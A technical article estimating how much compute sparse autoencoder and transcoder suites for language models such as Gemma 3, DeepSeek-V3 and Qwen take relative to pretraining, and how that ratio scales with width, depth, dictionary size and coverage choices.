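R ≈ s × r × M × T_S / (6 × d × T_pre)

The table shows the effect of doubling one quantity. Every entry follows from the formula except those in the last row, which need a different formula.

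| What doubles | What stays fixed | Suite FLOP | Pretraining FLOP | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Dictionaries per layer | × 2 | × 2 | Unchanged |
| Width | Expansion factor | × 4 | × 4 | Unchanged |
| Width | Dictionary size | × 2 | × 4 | Halves |
| Pretraining tokens | Tokens per dictionary | × 1 | × 2 | Halves |
| Depth, with a cross-layer transcoder | Latents per layer | Almost × 4 | × 2 | Almost doubles |

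Developers use both width policies. *Qwen-Scope* keeps the expansion factor at 16 for all five of its dense models, whose widths range from 2,048 to 5,120, so its dictionaries grow from 32K to 80K latents. Google used the same dictionary sizes on every model in Gemma Scope 2. Which policy is better depends on how many latents a wider model needs, which can't be determined from the formula.

### Gemma Scope 2, from 270M to 27B

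McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 and 262,144 latents (labelled 16K and 256K) at every layer of five Gemma 3 models. The expansion factor of the larger dictionaries falls from 410 in the narrowest model to 49 in the widest (calculated).

The technical paper, its appendices and the announcement don't give the fraction of pretraining compute this took or the number of training tokens. The estimates below therefore assume the same token counts as in the first suite, where Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion for 16K dictionaries and 8 billion for 262K ones.

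The other inputs are public. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the number of weights and pretraining tokens for the four larger models, and Google's model card, *gemma 3 270m*, gives the token count for the smallest. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) gives the layer dimensions of the 1B and 27B models. As before, one pass covers both dictionary sizes at the three usual sites in every layer, at one sparsity setting. The last four columns are calculated.

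| Model | Width | Layers | Pretraining tokens | Expansion factor at 256K | FLOP for one pass | R | R if pretrained on 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 640 | 18 | 6 trillion | 410 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 11% | 4.7% |
| 1B | 1,152 | 26 | 2 trillion | 228 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 19% | 2.7% |
| 4B | 2,560 | 34 | 4 trillion | 102 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| 12B | 3,840 | 48 | 12 trillion | 68 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
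| 27B | 5,376 | 62 | 14 trillion | 49 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

R falls by a factor of about 18 from the 1B model to the 27B model. The short formula gives a factor of 33, because the 27B model is 4.7 times as wide and was pretrained on 7 times as many tokens. The actual fall is smaller because the 1B model has about twice as many weights relative to L × d² as the 27B model, so its pretraining took more compute than the formula implies (all calculated). Almost a third of the 1B model's weights are embeddings, and its MLPs are unusually wide.

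The 270M model has the highest expansion factor but not the highest R, because Google trained it on three times as many tokens as the 1B model. Its embeddings, which make up 170 million of its 270 million weights according to Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*, affect R even more. Leaving them out of the pretraining compute would raise R from 11 to 30 per cent (calculated).

In the last column, which assumes 14 trillion pretraining tokens for every model, R falls steadily as the models get wider. It no longer falls if the expansion factor is fixed. Under the same token assumption, training one dictionary per site with an expansion factor of 16 on 8 billion tokens would take 0.18 per cent of pretraining compute for the 270M model and 0.33 per cent for the 27B model (calculated).

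### How firm these percentages are

The assumed token counts are the largest source of uncertainty, since R is proportional to them. The published settings give only a rough minimum. McDougall and colleagues increase the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 50,000 steps, with 4,096 activations per step, so a run that completes this stage uses at least 205 million tokens. With 205 million tokens, one pass over the 27B model would take about 0.03 per cent of its pretraining compute (both figures are calculated). Runs this short seem unlikely, given the 110 petabytes of stored data.

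Pretraining compute is also uncertain, especially for the small models. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) estimates 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP for the 1B model and 3.3 × 10^24 for the 27B model, which are 2.9 and 1.5 times what the 6N rule gives (ratios calculated). The difference is probably due to attention over long texts, which 6N leaves out. Google pretrained the models on sequences of 32K tokens, but five out of six attention layers cover only the previous 1,024 tokens. With that limit, attention adds at most about 31 per cent to pretraining compute for the 1B model and 12 per cent for the 27B model, which would make R about 14 per cent and 0.9 per cent respectively (all calculated).

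Distillation makes a much bigger difference. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* says all its models were trained with distillation, and *Scaling with Collapse* gives a second set of totals that include the larger model's forward passes. Those passes add about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to each of the 1B, 4B and 12B models (calculated), even though Google trained the 12B model on six times as many tokens as the 1B. This matches a forward pass of the 27B model over its 14 trillion training tokens, so it's probably too high for the smaller models.

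If the 27B model was the teacher and processed only the tokens that each smaller model trained on, R would be 1.9 per cent for the 1B model, 2.0 per cent for the 4B and 1.0 per cent for the 12B (calculated). The steep decline in R from 19 to 1.7 per cent therefore depends on leaving the teacher out of the calculation.

One pass also covers only part of the release. If Google trained every combination of size, sparsity target and transcoder type, the dictionaries covering every layer of the base models took 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.5 times the total for the first Gemma Scope. On the same assumption, the 27B model's dictionaries took 3.6 per cent as much compute as its pretraining, compared with 63 per cent for the 1B model (all calculated).

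McDougall and colleagues also trained a wider range of sizes at four depths in each model, including residual-stream dictionaries with 1M latents. If the 1M dictionaries were trained on 16 billion tokens, as in the first suite, these would add 1.0 per cent of pretraining compute for the 27B model and 41 per cent for the 1B (calculated). Google may therefore have used about as much compute on dictionaries for the 1B model as on pretraining it, before counting the chat versions.

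### Where depth stops cancelling

Depth cancels only if the dictionaries for one layer cost the same however many layers the model has. This isn't true of a cross-layer transcoder, because each latent needs a decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. With M latents in each of L layers, the weights add up to:

M × d × L × (L + 3) / 2

Ordinary transcoders with as many latents have 2 × M × d × L weights. The cross-layer design therefore has (L + 3)/4 times as many, which is about 16 times at 62 layers (calculated). For a model of the standard shape, dense training gives:

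R ≈ e × (L + 3) × T_S / (24 × T_pre)

The transcoder's compute grows roughly with the square of the depth, while the model's grows in proportion to depth, so the ratio R rises almost in proportion to depth. The developer can avoid this by fixing the total number of latents across all layers, but deeper models then get fewer latents per layer.

McDougall and colleagues describe the same scaling, with naive FLOP and parameter counts growing as L² and the size of each input batch growing as L. They report that sparse kernels make the effective FLOP grow almost linearly. This is plausible because each layer has only one encoder, and nearly all the decoder arithmetic is multiplication by zero, which these kernels skip. For a 62-layer model with 32,768 latents per layer and 150 active in total, the remaining arithmetic outside the encoders' forward pass would be less than 1 per cent of the arithmetic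 within it (calculated). R would then be almost independent of depth again.

Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of weights, which still grows as L². On Gemma 3 27B, a cross-layer transcoder with 32,768 latents per layer would have 355 billion weights, 13 times as many as the language model. Training it at 16 bytes per weight would require 5.7 TB of memory, or 71 GPUs with 80 GB each, not counting activations. The same design on the 1B model would have 14 billion weights and require three of these GPUs. All of these figures are calculated. To fit the weights in memory, McDougall and colleagues split the decoder weights across many devices. They split the data as little as possible, because devices that work on different data have to exchange gradients.

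Google released cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. Memory and communication seem more likely than compute to be the reasons for stopping there. Even with dense training on 8 billion tokens, the 27B example would take 0.75 per cent of the model's pretraining compute, which is less than one pass with ordinary SAEs would take (calculated).

All five models have crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several layers at once. Each crosscoder in the release covers only four layers. Each latent reads from one of these layers and writes to that layer and any later ones among the four, so a crosscoder needs 4 encoder matrices and 10 decoder matrices (calculated), regardless of the model's depth.

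It's less clear how much the released cross-layer transcoders benefited from sparse kernels. The kernels suit methods that fix the number of active latents in advance, such as BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest latents across a whole batch. In an appendix, McDougall and colleagues say they typically train multi-layer models with BatchTopK and convert them to JumpReLU afterwards. They also describe BatchTopK training there as an experiment and say that extending the kernels to JumpReLU brought no benefit at their scale. In its post about the release, Google DeepMind describes all the models as JumpReLU models trained with a penalty on L0, which doesn't sound like BatchTopK.

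A second saving comes from starting with existing dictionaries, which shortens training. McDougall and colleagues build each multi-layer model from finished single-layer ones. They go through the layers in order, pick latents from each dictionary, and mark the most similar latents in later layers to avoid picking the same concept twice. The new model starts with many active latents, and training reduces that number to the target over 50,000 steps. Only a team that already has the single-layer suite can use this method.

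Draye and colleagues report times for two runs, both on eight H100s. Their transcoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 latents per layer and took 5 hours and 4 minutes to train on 209 million tokens. The one for Llama-3.2-1B has 65,536 per layer and took 17 hours and 35 minutes on 307 million. Under the dense rule, the Llama run works out at 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.06 per cent of the model's pretraining compute. R is this low mainly because the run was short. The GPUs' average speed works out at about 7 per cent of their 16-bit peak, far below the 50 per cent that Anthropic's researchers assumed in their cost estimates for Gemma 2. A cross-layer transcoder can therefore take several times more GPU time than its FLOP count suggests.

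Depth also does not cancel when each dictionary needs its own run of the language model. The number of dictionaries and the cost of each run both grow with L, so the total again grows as L². This happens when activations are recomputed for every dictionary. It also happens in end-to-end finetuning, which trains a dictionary partly on how its reconstruction changes the model's predictions. For each token, this finetuning runs the language model once normally and once with the reconstruction in place, then backpropagates the gradient to the dictionary's layer. These steps take about 4N FLOP on average. For a 256K dictionary on the 27B model, that is more than six times the compute of the dictionary's own training step (calculated). McDougall and colleagues finetuned only a few selected dictionaries this way, and only briefly.

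### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, pretraining compute depends only on the active weights, but the compute for the dictionaries still depends on the width of the activations. If n is the number of active weights per layer, and the embeddings are small enough to ignore, the ratio becomes:

R ≈ 2 × s × r × d × M × T_S / (n × T_pre)

With the standard n = 12d², this is the same as the short formula. So the number to check for any new model is n/d².

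The open model DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active per token (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). It was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). The model is 7,168 wide and has 61 layers.

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts the weights layer by layer. A typical layer has 187 million weights for attention and 257 experts with 44 million each, for a total of 11.5 billion, or 224d². If each token uses nine experts, the active weights come to 585 million per layer, or 11.4d². Over 61 layers, and with the output matrix, that makes 36.6 billion, which agrees with the published 37 billion. (The multiples of d² and the active counts are calculated.)

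Counting only active weights, DeepSeek-V3 is therefore very close to the standard shape. The short formula 12Ld² gives 37.6 billion (calculated), so it fits this model better than it fits any of the Gemma models.

The following calculation uses the same pass as for Gemma 3, with 16K and 256K dictionaries at three sites. It assumes the developer reads the attention output after the last linear map, so the activation vectors at all three sites have length 7,168.

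| Quantity (calculated) | Value |
|---|---|
| Expansion factor at 256K | 37 |
| Pretraining FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| FLOP for one pass | 3.4 × 10^22 |
| R, using active weights | 1.0% |
| R, if all weights counted | 0.06% |

DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 1.0 per cent is almost the same as Gemma 3 27B's, although DeepSeek-V3 has 25 times as many weights in total (calculated). Using the total number of weights would make the ratio 18 times too small.

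A well-funded group could afford one pass. DeepSeek reports using 180,000 H800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens of pretraining. At the same speed, the pass would take about 28,000 GPU-hours and cost about $55,000 at $2 per GPU-hour (both calculated). It would probably run more slowly, since DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for much of its training and dictionary training usually uses 16 or 32 bits.

Producing the activations also requires more memory than the FLOP count implies. The model may use any expert for the next token, so all 671 billion weights have to be available. At 16-bit precision they take up 1.34 TB, which requires at least 17 GPUs with 80 GB each (calculated), while a dense model with the same number of active weights would fit on one.

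Other mixture-of-experts models may not have active weights close to 12d² per layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B is fairly close, at about 15d² with its embeddings included. But if DeepSeek-V3 used four experts per token instead of nine, with the same width and training data, R would rise by almost 60 per cent (both figures are calculated). At the same width, dictionaries for sparser models take more compute relative to pretraining, because sparsity reduces the pretraining compute but not the length of the activations.

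Developers may also want larger dictionaries for mixture-of-experts models. In *Qwen-Scope*, one of the two dictionaries for each layer of these models has an expansion factor of 64 instead of 16, to capture more fine-grained features. With the same token counts, this makes R 2.5 times as high under the short formula (calculated).

Total weight count is also a poor guide to pretraining compute for some of Google's newer models. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a dense model with 31 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active. If Google trained both on the same number of tokens, the dense model took about eight times as much pretraining compute, so a suite of dictionaries of the same total size would have about eight times the ratio on the mixture-of-experts model (both calculated). The smallest Gemma 4 model isn't a mixture of experts,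 but only 2.3 billion of its 5 billion weights are "effective". Most of the rest are extra embeddings for each layer, which the model looks up instead of multiplying, so its pretraining compute should be based on the 2.3 billion.

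## How the ratio grows with dictionary size

If each dictionary trains on a fixed number of tokens, R is proportional to the dictionary size M, so doubling the number of latents doubles the share of pretraining compute. But larger dictionaries generally need more tokens to train well, so training compute grows faster than M. OpenAI's measurements suggest it grows roughly as M^1.6.

### How many tokens a larger dictionary needs

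Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small and of several models built like GPT-4, including GPT-4. In one set of runs, they trained each dictionary until its reconstruction error had almost stopped falling. The number of tokens this took grew with dictionary size M, roughly as M^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and M^0.65 for GPT-4. Compute per token is proportional to M, so total compute grew roughly as M^1.6 for GPT-2 Small and M^1.65 for GPT-4. At an exponent of 1.6, doubling M takes about 3 times the compute, and increasing it tenfold takes about 40 times the compute (calculated).

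The exponents are rough, especially for GPT-4, because the token count depends on the learning rate and Gao and colleagues tried only a coarse range of rates. They also come from one fairly late layer in each model. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, dictionaries for earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge, so a suite that covers every layer may need more tokens than estimates based on these runs.

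Gao and colleagues write that this trend "must break at some point". If tokens keep growing more slowly than M, the average latent has fewer examples to learn from. Eventually tokens would have to grow about as fast as M, and compute as M^2. Anthropic's scaling law is already close to that, since its best number of training steps grows only slightly more slowly than its best number of latents. But that law describes the best way to use a fixed compute budget, which may not involve training any dictionary to convergence. Gao and colleagues think a sensible token budget lies somewhere between the compute-optimal number of tokens and the number needed for convergence.

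OpenAI's largest dictionary has 16 million latents. OpenAI trained it on 40 billion tokens and didn't have enough compute to reach convergence. One test checked whether single latents could predict known properties of a text, such as its language or sentiment. The dictionary began to develop latents for these properties only after about 10 billion tokens, more than the 8 billion that most Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on in total. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's batches were 32 times larger, so its dictionary had received far fewer updates by then. Still, it suggests that a training set that is ample for 131,072 latents can be too small for 16 million.

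### How much the extra latents improve reconstruction

For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the reconstruction error at convergence to the dictionary size M and the number of active latents k:

error ≈ exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln M − 0.042 ln k × ln M) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 means that the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation. With 32 active latents, the formula simplifies to:

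error ≈ 1.49 × M^−0.163 + 0.20

This gives an error of 0.42 at 131,072 latents and 0.30 at 16 million. Halving the part of the error that depends on M takes about 70 times as many latents and, with tokens growing as M^0.65, roughly a thousand times the compute. The other part, 0.20, doesn't depend on M at all. (These figures and the simplified formula are calculated.)

Even the 16M dictionary loses a lot of information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

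With k fixed, Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model needs more dictionary latents to reach the same error, and that its error falls more slowly as latents are added. They don't give a formula for how many more. If dictionary training tokens grow as M^0.6, R is proportional to M^1.6 / (d × T_pre). A model twice as wide, pretrained on the same number of tokens, can then have dictionaries 1.54 times as large at the same R (calculated). If it needs more latents than that to reach the same error, R rises with width.

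Part of the steep fall in R across the Gemma Scope 2 models likely reflects a fall in dictionary quality. At equal sparsity, the dictionaries for the 27B model probably reconstruct its activations less well than dictionaries of the same size do for the smaller models.

### Gemma Scope's smaller increase

Lieberum and colleagues raised the token count much less steeply. Between 16K and 1M latents, M grows by a factor of 64 and the number of tokens by a factor of only 4, an exponent of one third. The last column of the table shows the calculated number of tokens each size would have needed if 4 billion were just enough for 16K and the requirement grew as M^0.6.

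| Dictionary size | Tokens used | Tokens at M^0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| 32K | 8 billion | 6 billion |
| 131K | 8 billion | 14 billion |
| 524K | 8 billion | 32 billion |
| 1M | 16 billion | 49 billion |

On these assumptions, the 524K dictionaries were trained on a quarter of the tokens they needed, and the 1M dictionaries on a third. But the 16K dictionaries may have needed far fewer than 4 billion tokens. If they converged after 1 billion, dictionaries of every size in the table had enough. The token counts alone don't show which case is closer to the truth, and the exponent could also be different for Gemma.

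If the wide dictionaries did stop training too early, their latents for rare concepts probably suffered most, because those had the fewest examples. Comparisons between sizes would also underestimate the benefit of extra width, since each dictionary in the series from 32K to 524K used 8 billion tokens, which would have left the wider ones further from convergence.

Training the 1M dictionaries on 49 billion tokens instead of 16 billion would have raised Gemma Scope's total compute from 14.9 to about 23 per cent of Gemma 2 9B's pretraining compute, assuming five sparsity settings as before (calculated).

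### When the suite takes as much compute as the model

To see where the suite's compute catches up with the model's, take a language model with a width of 8,192, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. The suite covers three sites in every layer, with one dictionary and one sparsity setting at each. Setting R to 1 in the short formula gives:

M × T_S = 6 × d × T_pre / (s × r) = 6 × 8,192 × 15 trillion / 3 ≈ 2.5 × 10^17

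If every dictionary trains on 8 billion tokens, training the suite takes as much compute as training the model when each site has 31 million latents. If the number of tokens grows with M, the suite reaches that point with far fewer latents. Every case in the table starts from 8 billion tokens at 131,072 latents. The last column assumes that sparse kernels reach their theoretical limit and cut the arithmetic sixfold. All the results are calculated rather than measured.

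| How tokens grow | Latents per site at R = 1 | Tokens per dictionary | Latents per site at R = 1, with sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 31 million | 8 billion | 184 million |
| As M^(1/3), as in Gemma Scope | 7.9 million | 31 billion | 30 million |
| As M^0.6 | 4.0 million | 62 billion | 12 million |
| In proportion to M | 2.0 million | 122 billion | 4.9 million |

Larger dictionaries also need more tokens, which grow as M^0.6, so a sixfold saving allows only 3 times as many latents. Training at six sparsity settings instead of one would cancel the saving.

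Dictionaries of this size would also be hard to store and train. With 4 million latents, each of the suite's 240 dictionaries would have 65 billion weights, about as many as an 80-layer language model with the same width and a standard shape (calculated).

The next table repeats the example with different numbers of latents per site, to test Anthropic's claim that finding every feature would take much more compute than training the model. Each entry is calculated as the suite's compute divided by the model's pretraining compute.

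| Latents per site | 8 billion tokens | Tokens as M^0.6 | Tokens as M^0.6, with sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 34 million | 1.1 | 30 | 5 |
| 1 billion | 33 | 7,000 | 1,200 |

Anthropic's researchers thought that even their 34M dictionary probably had orders of magnitude fewer features than its layer. If they were right and the example model has as many features, the claim is true by a wide margin, even with sparse kernels. If 1 million latents per site are enough, the claim is false. The row for a billion latents extends OpenAI's trend to 60 times the size of its largest dictionary, so it is only a rough estimate.

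The claim therefore depends mostly on how many latents a complete dictionary needs, and nobody knows that number.

### Reasons to expect very many

The main argument is that rare concepts require large dictionaries. By the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Language models know many concepts that rare. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, can name dozens of streets in many parts of London.

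Templeton and colleagues speculate that their result may be connected to Zipf's law, by which the nth most common word in a language is about 1/n as common as the first. If features follow the same law, the millionth would be about a tenth as common as the hundred-thousandth. This distribution has no obvious end, so each increase in dictionary size would add features for another set of rarer concepts.

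They also found some concepts that appear only in larger dictionaries. The 4M and 34M dictionaries have a group of latents for earthquakes near their San Francisco latents. The 1M dictionary has no similar latent in that neighbourhood that could have split to produce them.

The model's width puts little limit on the number of features it can represent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory of how many features fit in a vector of a given length. With a suitable code and a good enough method of reading it, the length needs to grow only in proportion to the number of features active at once, times a factor that is logarithmic in the total number of features. A vector of 8,192 numbers could therefore, in principle, hold vastly more features than any dictionary has latents. This is a limit on storage, though, and a real model may hold far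 fewer features.

The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* mentions theory and experiments suggesting that the number of things a model can store grows with the square of its residual stream's width. For a width of 8,192, the square is 67 million. If a suite needed that many latents per site, training it would take 2.2 times the model's pretraining compute at 8 billion tokens, or 92 times if tokens grew as M^0.6 (all three figures are calculated). The quadratic rule doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so the true number could be much lower or higher than 67 million.

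The number of dead latents also affects how large a dictionary has to be. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of latents died in some of Gao and colleagues' tests. When they added an auxiliary loss and initialised each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, only 7 per cent died in their 16M dictionary. That left about 15.6 million live latents (calculated), compared with 12 million in Anthropic's 34M dictionary. Better training can therefore reduce the required M severalfold, but not by the orders of magnitude that matter here.

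### Reasons to doubt that width buys coverage

A larger dictionary can lower its training loss without representing anything new. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, a dictionary with infinitely many latents, only one active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate latent for each, without explaining anything. Feature splitting, as with Anthropic's San Francisco latents, is a milder version.

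Lieberum and colleagues found that most latents fire less often as the dictionary gets wider. Either adding latents for rare concepts or splitting a common latent into several specialised ones would have this effect, so firing frequencies don't distinguish new features from split ones.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out when most extra latents could go to splitting features the dictionary already covers. They treat training as dividing a fixed number of latents among the model's features. If every feature is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each. A dictionary with M latents then does best by covering the M most common features, so each extra latent adds a new feature.

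Some features, called feature manifolds, vary continuously in two or more dimensions, such as a position on a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew and each covered a shorter arc. In a real dictionary, latents used this way would be unavailable for rare features.

Whether this matters depends on α and β, where the frequency of the ith most common feature falls as i^−(1+α) and the loss on one manifold falls as n^−β when n latents cover it.

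- If α is smaller than β, the number of features covered grows in proportion to M.
- If β is smaller than α, the number grows only as M^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of latents that add a feature shrinks towards zero.

In one simulation, a single manifold is the most common feature and every other feature needs one latent. When β is far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents covers only 3 million features.

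If real dictionaries behave like this, covering more features takes much more compute than M^1.6 suggests. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, the number of features covered grows as M^0.7, so covering ten times as many features takes 27 times the latents and about 190 times the compute, compared with 40 times the compute if each latent adds a feature (calculated).

Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real dictionaries. When they trained on points from the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss fell very slowly, with β around 0.05, and was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They consider the second setup more realistic, because real features vary in intensity, and call it probably the strongest argument that manifolds aren't a problem.

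They also tried to estimate α from how often the latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries fire. From the 100th to the 10,000th most common latent, frequency falls as rank to the power −0.57 in one dictionary and −0.74 in the other. They take this to mean an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but by their own definition the power is −(1+α), which makes α negative. That would put both dictionaries in the harmless case, at least over that range. A slope this shallow can't continue forever, because the average number of active latents per token would grow without limit. Splitting may also have distorted the frequencies, so this is weak evidence either way.

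If many latents covered the same manifold, their decoder directions should be nearly identical. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a nearly identical neighbour, and in the one they examined more closely, those neighbours were dead. Near-duplicates were much more common in a dictionary for Inception-v1, an image model, but these may just be redundant copies produced by the training method.

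A test on very small networks suggests that the sparsity setting also matters. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a task with a known, limited set of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew from 32 to 1,024 latents (sizes calculated), the number of features found levelled off with a moderate sparsity penalty, but kept rising with a very weak one because features were split. A rising count therefore doesn't prove that a model has more features to find. The test can't show whether or where the count would level off for a large language model, whose features may not form a limited set.

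Reconstruction error also improves more slowly as the dictionary grows. Shi and colleagues cite a fit by Engels and colleagues for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, in which the share of variance left unexplained is 0.186 + 2.708 × M^−0.317, where M is the number of latents. By this formula, 25 per cent is unexplained at 131,072 latents, 22 per cent at 1 million and 20 per cent at 31 million (calculated). The largest of these dictionaries would still miss most of what the smallest misses. The constant 0.186 is an extrapolation from the sizes tested, and Shi and colleagues warn that it isn't a proven limit for every method.

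At least some of the missing part may be noise rather than undiscovered features. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on random vectors as long as GPT-2 Small's activations. The error fell only as M^−0.04, compared with about M^−0.26 for real activations, so even a modest amount of noise would make the error level off as M grows. Extra latents may still be useful when the error curve is nearly flat. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens contributes almost nothing to the average error, so a dictionary could gain millions of latents for rare concepts while its error barely falls.

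## What is saved by covering less of the model

A team that wants to spend less than a full suite costs can make narrower dictionaries, or it can leave things out. The suite formula, written as a product of coverage choices, shows what each cut is worth:

suite FLOP ≈ layers × sites × sparsity settings × model versions × (12dM × T_S, added up over the dictionary sizes)

Here each kind of transcoder counts as a separate site. The number of versions is 1 for the base model alone and 2 if the chat model also gets dictionaries trained the same way.

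### Three options for one model

The table shows the cost of some options for Gemma 3 27B. "Everything" means the set that Google lists for every layer of the base model: SAEs at the three usual sites and transcoders with and without a skip path, all in two sizes (16K and 256K) with two sparsity settings. The last row combines the cuts in the two rows above it. All figures are calculated, assuming 4 billion tokens for each 16K dictionary, 8 billion for each 256K one, and activations stored at 32-bit precision.

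| Coverage | Dictionaries | Training FLOP | Share of pretraining | Activations on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,240 | 8.2 × 10^22 | 3.6% | 40 PB |
| Residual stream only, all 62 layers | 248 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 0.76% | 11 PB |
| Everything, but at four layers | 80 | 5.3 × 10^21 | 0.23% | 2.6 PB |
| Residual stream only, at four layers | 16 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 0.05% | 0.7 PB |

At the GPU price and speed assumed in the earlier storage comparison, training would cost about $114,000 for the first row and $1,600 for the last (calculated).

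Covering the whole model takes a lot of compute mainly when the dictionaries are wide. A 256K dictionary has 16 times as many latents as a 16K one and trains on twice as many tokens, so it takes 32 times the compute. If the team kept every layer, site and sparsity setting but trained only the 16K dictionaries, the suite would take 0.11 per cent of pretraining compute, less than half of what the four-layer option takes (calculated).

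The savings are also limited because the language model still has to produce the activations. One shared forward pass over 8 billion tokens adds about half a per cent to the compute for training the full set of dictionaries, but about a third to the compute for training the 16 in the last row. For a single 256K dictionary halfway through the model, the forward pass takes more compute than training the dictionary. All these figures are calculated.

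### How published suites ration coverage

Google saved the most by limiting its widest range of settings to four depths, at 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through each model. At those layers, McDougall and colleagues list three sparsity levels, a middle dictionary size of 64K and, for the residual stream, dictionaries of size 1M. Extending this range from four layers to all 62 in the 27B model would raise the compute needed from 1.0 to nearly 16 per cent of that used for pretraining. Both percentages are calculated using 16 billion training tokens for each dictionary of size 1M.

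Google DeepMind's advice to users splits along the same line. For finding features connected with a behaviour, it recommends the residual-stream dictionaries at the four depths, preferably the 256K ones. For circuits, it recommends skip transcoders at every layer, and suggests the 16K size because circuit analysis with wide dictionaries can itself become very compute-intensive. On the 27B model, one such set of transcoders takes 0.013 per cent of pretraining compute, less than the 0.024 per cent for the four wide dictionaries, even though it covers every layer. If both were trained on 8 billion tokens per dictionary, they would take about the same compute (all calculated).

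Training the chat versions from scratch would double the compute. Instead, McDougall and colleagues finetune the base-model dictionaries on conversations, with user prompts from two public datasets and replies from the Gemma models. They cite earlier DeepMind work in which most latents carried over from a base model to its chat version. At 3 billion tokens per dictionary, one of the token counts that would fit Google's storage figure, the chat versions would add about 1.4 per cent of pretraining compute to the 3.6 per cent for everything (calculated).

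*Qwen-Scope* keeps every layer but covers fewer sites and only one version of each model, the base version for six models and the chat version for Qwen3.5-27B. For its two mixture-of-experts models, it pairs each dictionary size with a single sparsity level, an L0 of 50 for 32K and an L0 of 100 for 128K. Training all four combinations would have doubled the compute. Because size and sparsity change together, researchers can't tell which one causes a difference between the two dictionaries.

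Smaller projects cover much less of the model. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder that covers only the fourth and fifth layers of a chess model. Its developers say they limited it to these layers because of compute constraints and because early tests found the most interpretable representations there.

### What other projects in 2026 report

Few releases give enough information to calculate a total cost. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models and gives the training dataset size for each. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives the training time for a single dictionary. The table adds the cross-layer transcoder by Draye and colleagues for comparison.

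| Project | Model | Coverage | Latents | Training tokens | Hardware or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Three sites, every layer | 16K and 65K | 5 billion | 14 H20 GPUs |
| Same | Qwen3-4B | Three sites, every layer | 16K | 7 billion | 14 H20 GPUs |
| Same | Qwen3-8B | Residual stream, first nine layers | 65K | 9 billion | 14 H20 GPUs |
| *Aligned Training* | Gemma 2 2B | Residual stream, one layer | 4K to 65K | 50 million | 13 minutes on one H100 per dictionary |
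| Draye and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Cross-layer transcoder, every layer | 65K per layer | 300 million | 17 hours on eight H100s |

He, Wang and colleagues list the compute required among their limitations, and plan to cover the rest of Qwen3-8B later. Dictionary training alone doesn't explain the delay. If each dictionary trained on the full dataset, the remaining 27 layers would take about 7.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than half of what the dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B took. But one full forward pass of the 8B model takes about five times as much compute per token as training one of these dictionaries (all figures calculated). If the team runs the model again for every layer, the forward passes use most of the compute.

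*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that training five transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 H200 GPU-hours, or 28 for each set of 34 transcoders (calculated). Training runs and sweeps at one layer of the same model took about 300. Experimenting at a single layer therefore used about twice as much compute as covering the whole model five times, although these figures are rough estimates and may include runs that the final paper didn't use.

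In a self-published, unreviewed project, one developer plans to cover the residual stream at all 35 layers of Google's Gemma 4 E2B, with 49,152 latents per layer, for under $20 on one A100 GPU. The first nine layers used 98 to 492 million tokens each. Training at one of them became unstable and ended with over 11,000 active latents per token, against a target of 500. The price is the developer's own claim, and it looks low unless several layers share each run of the language model.

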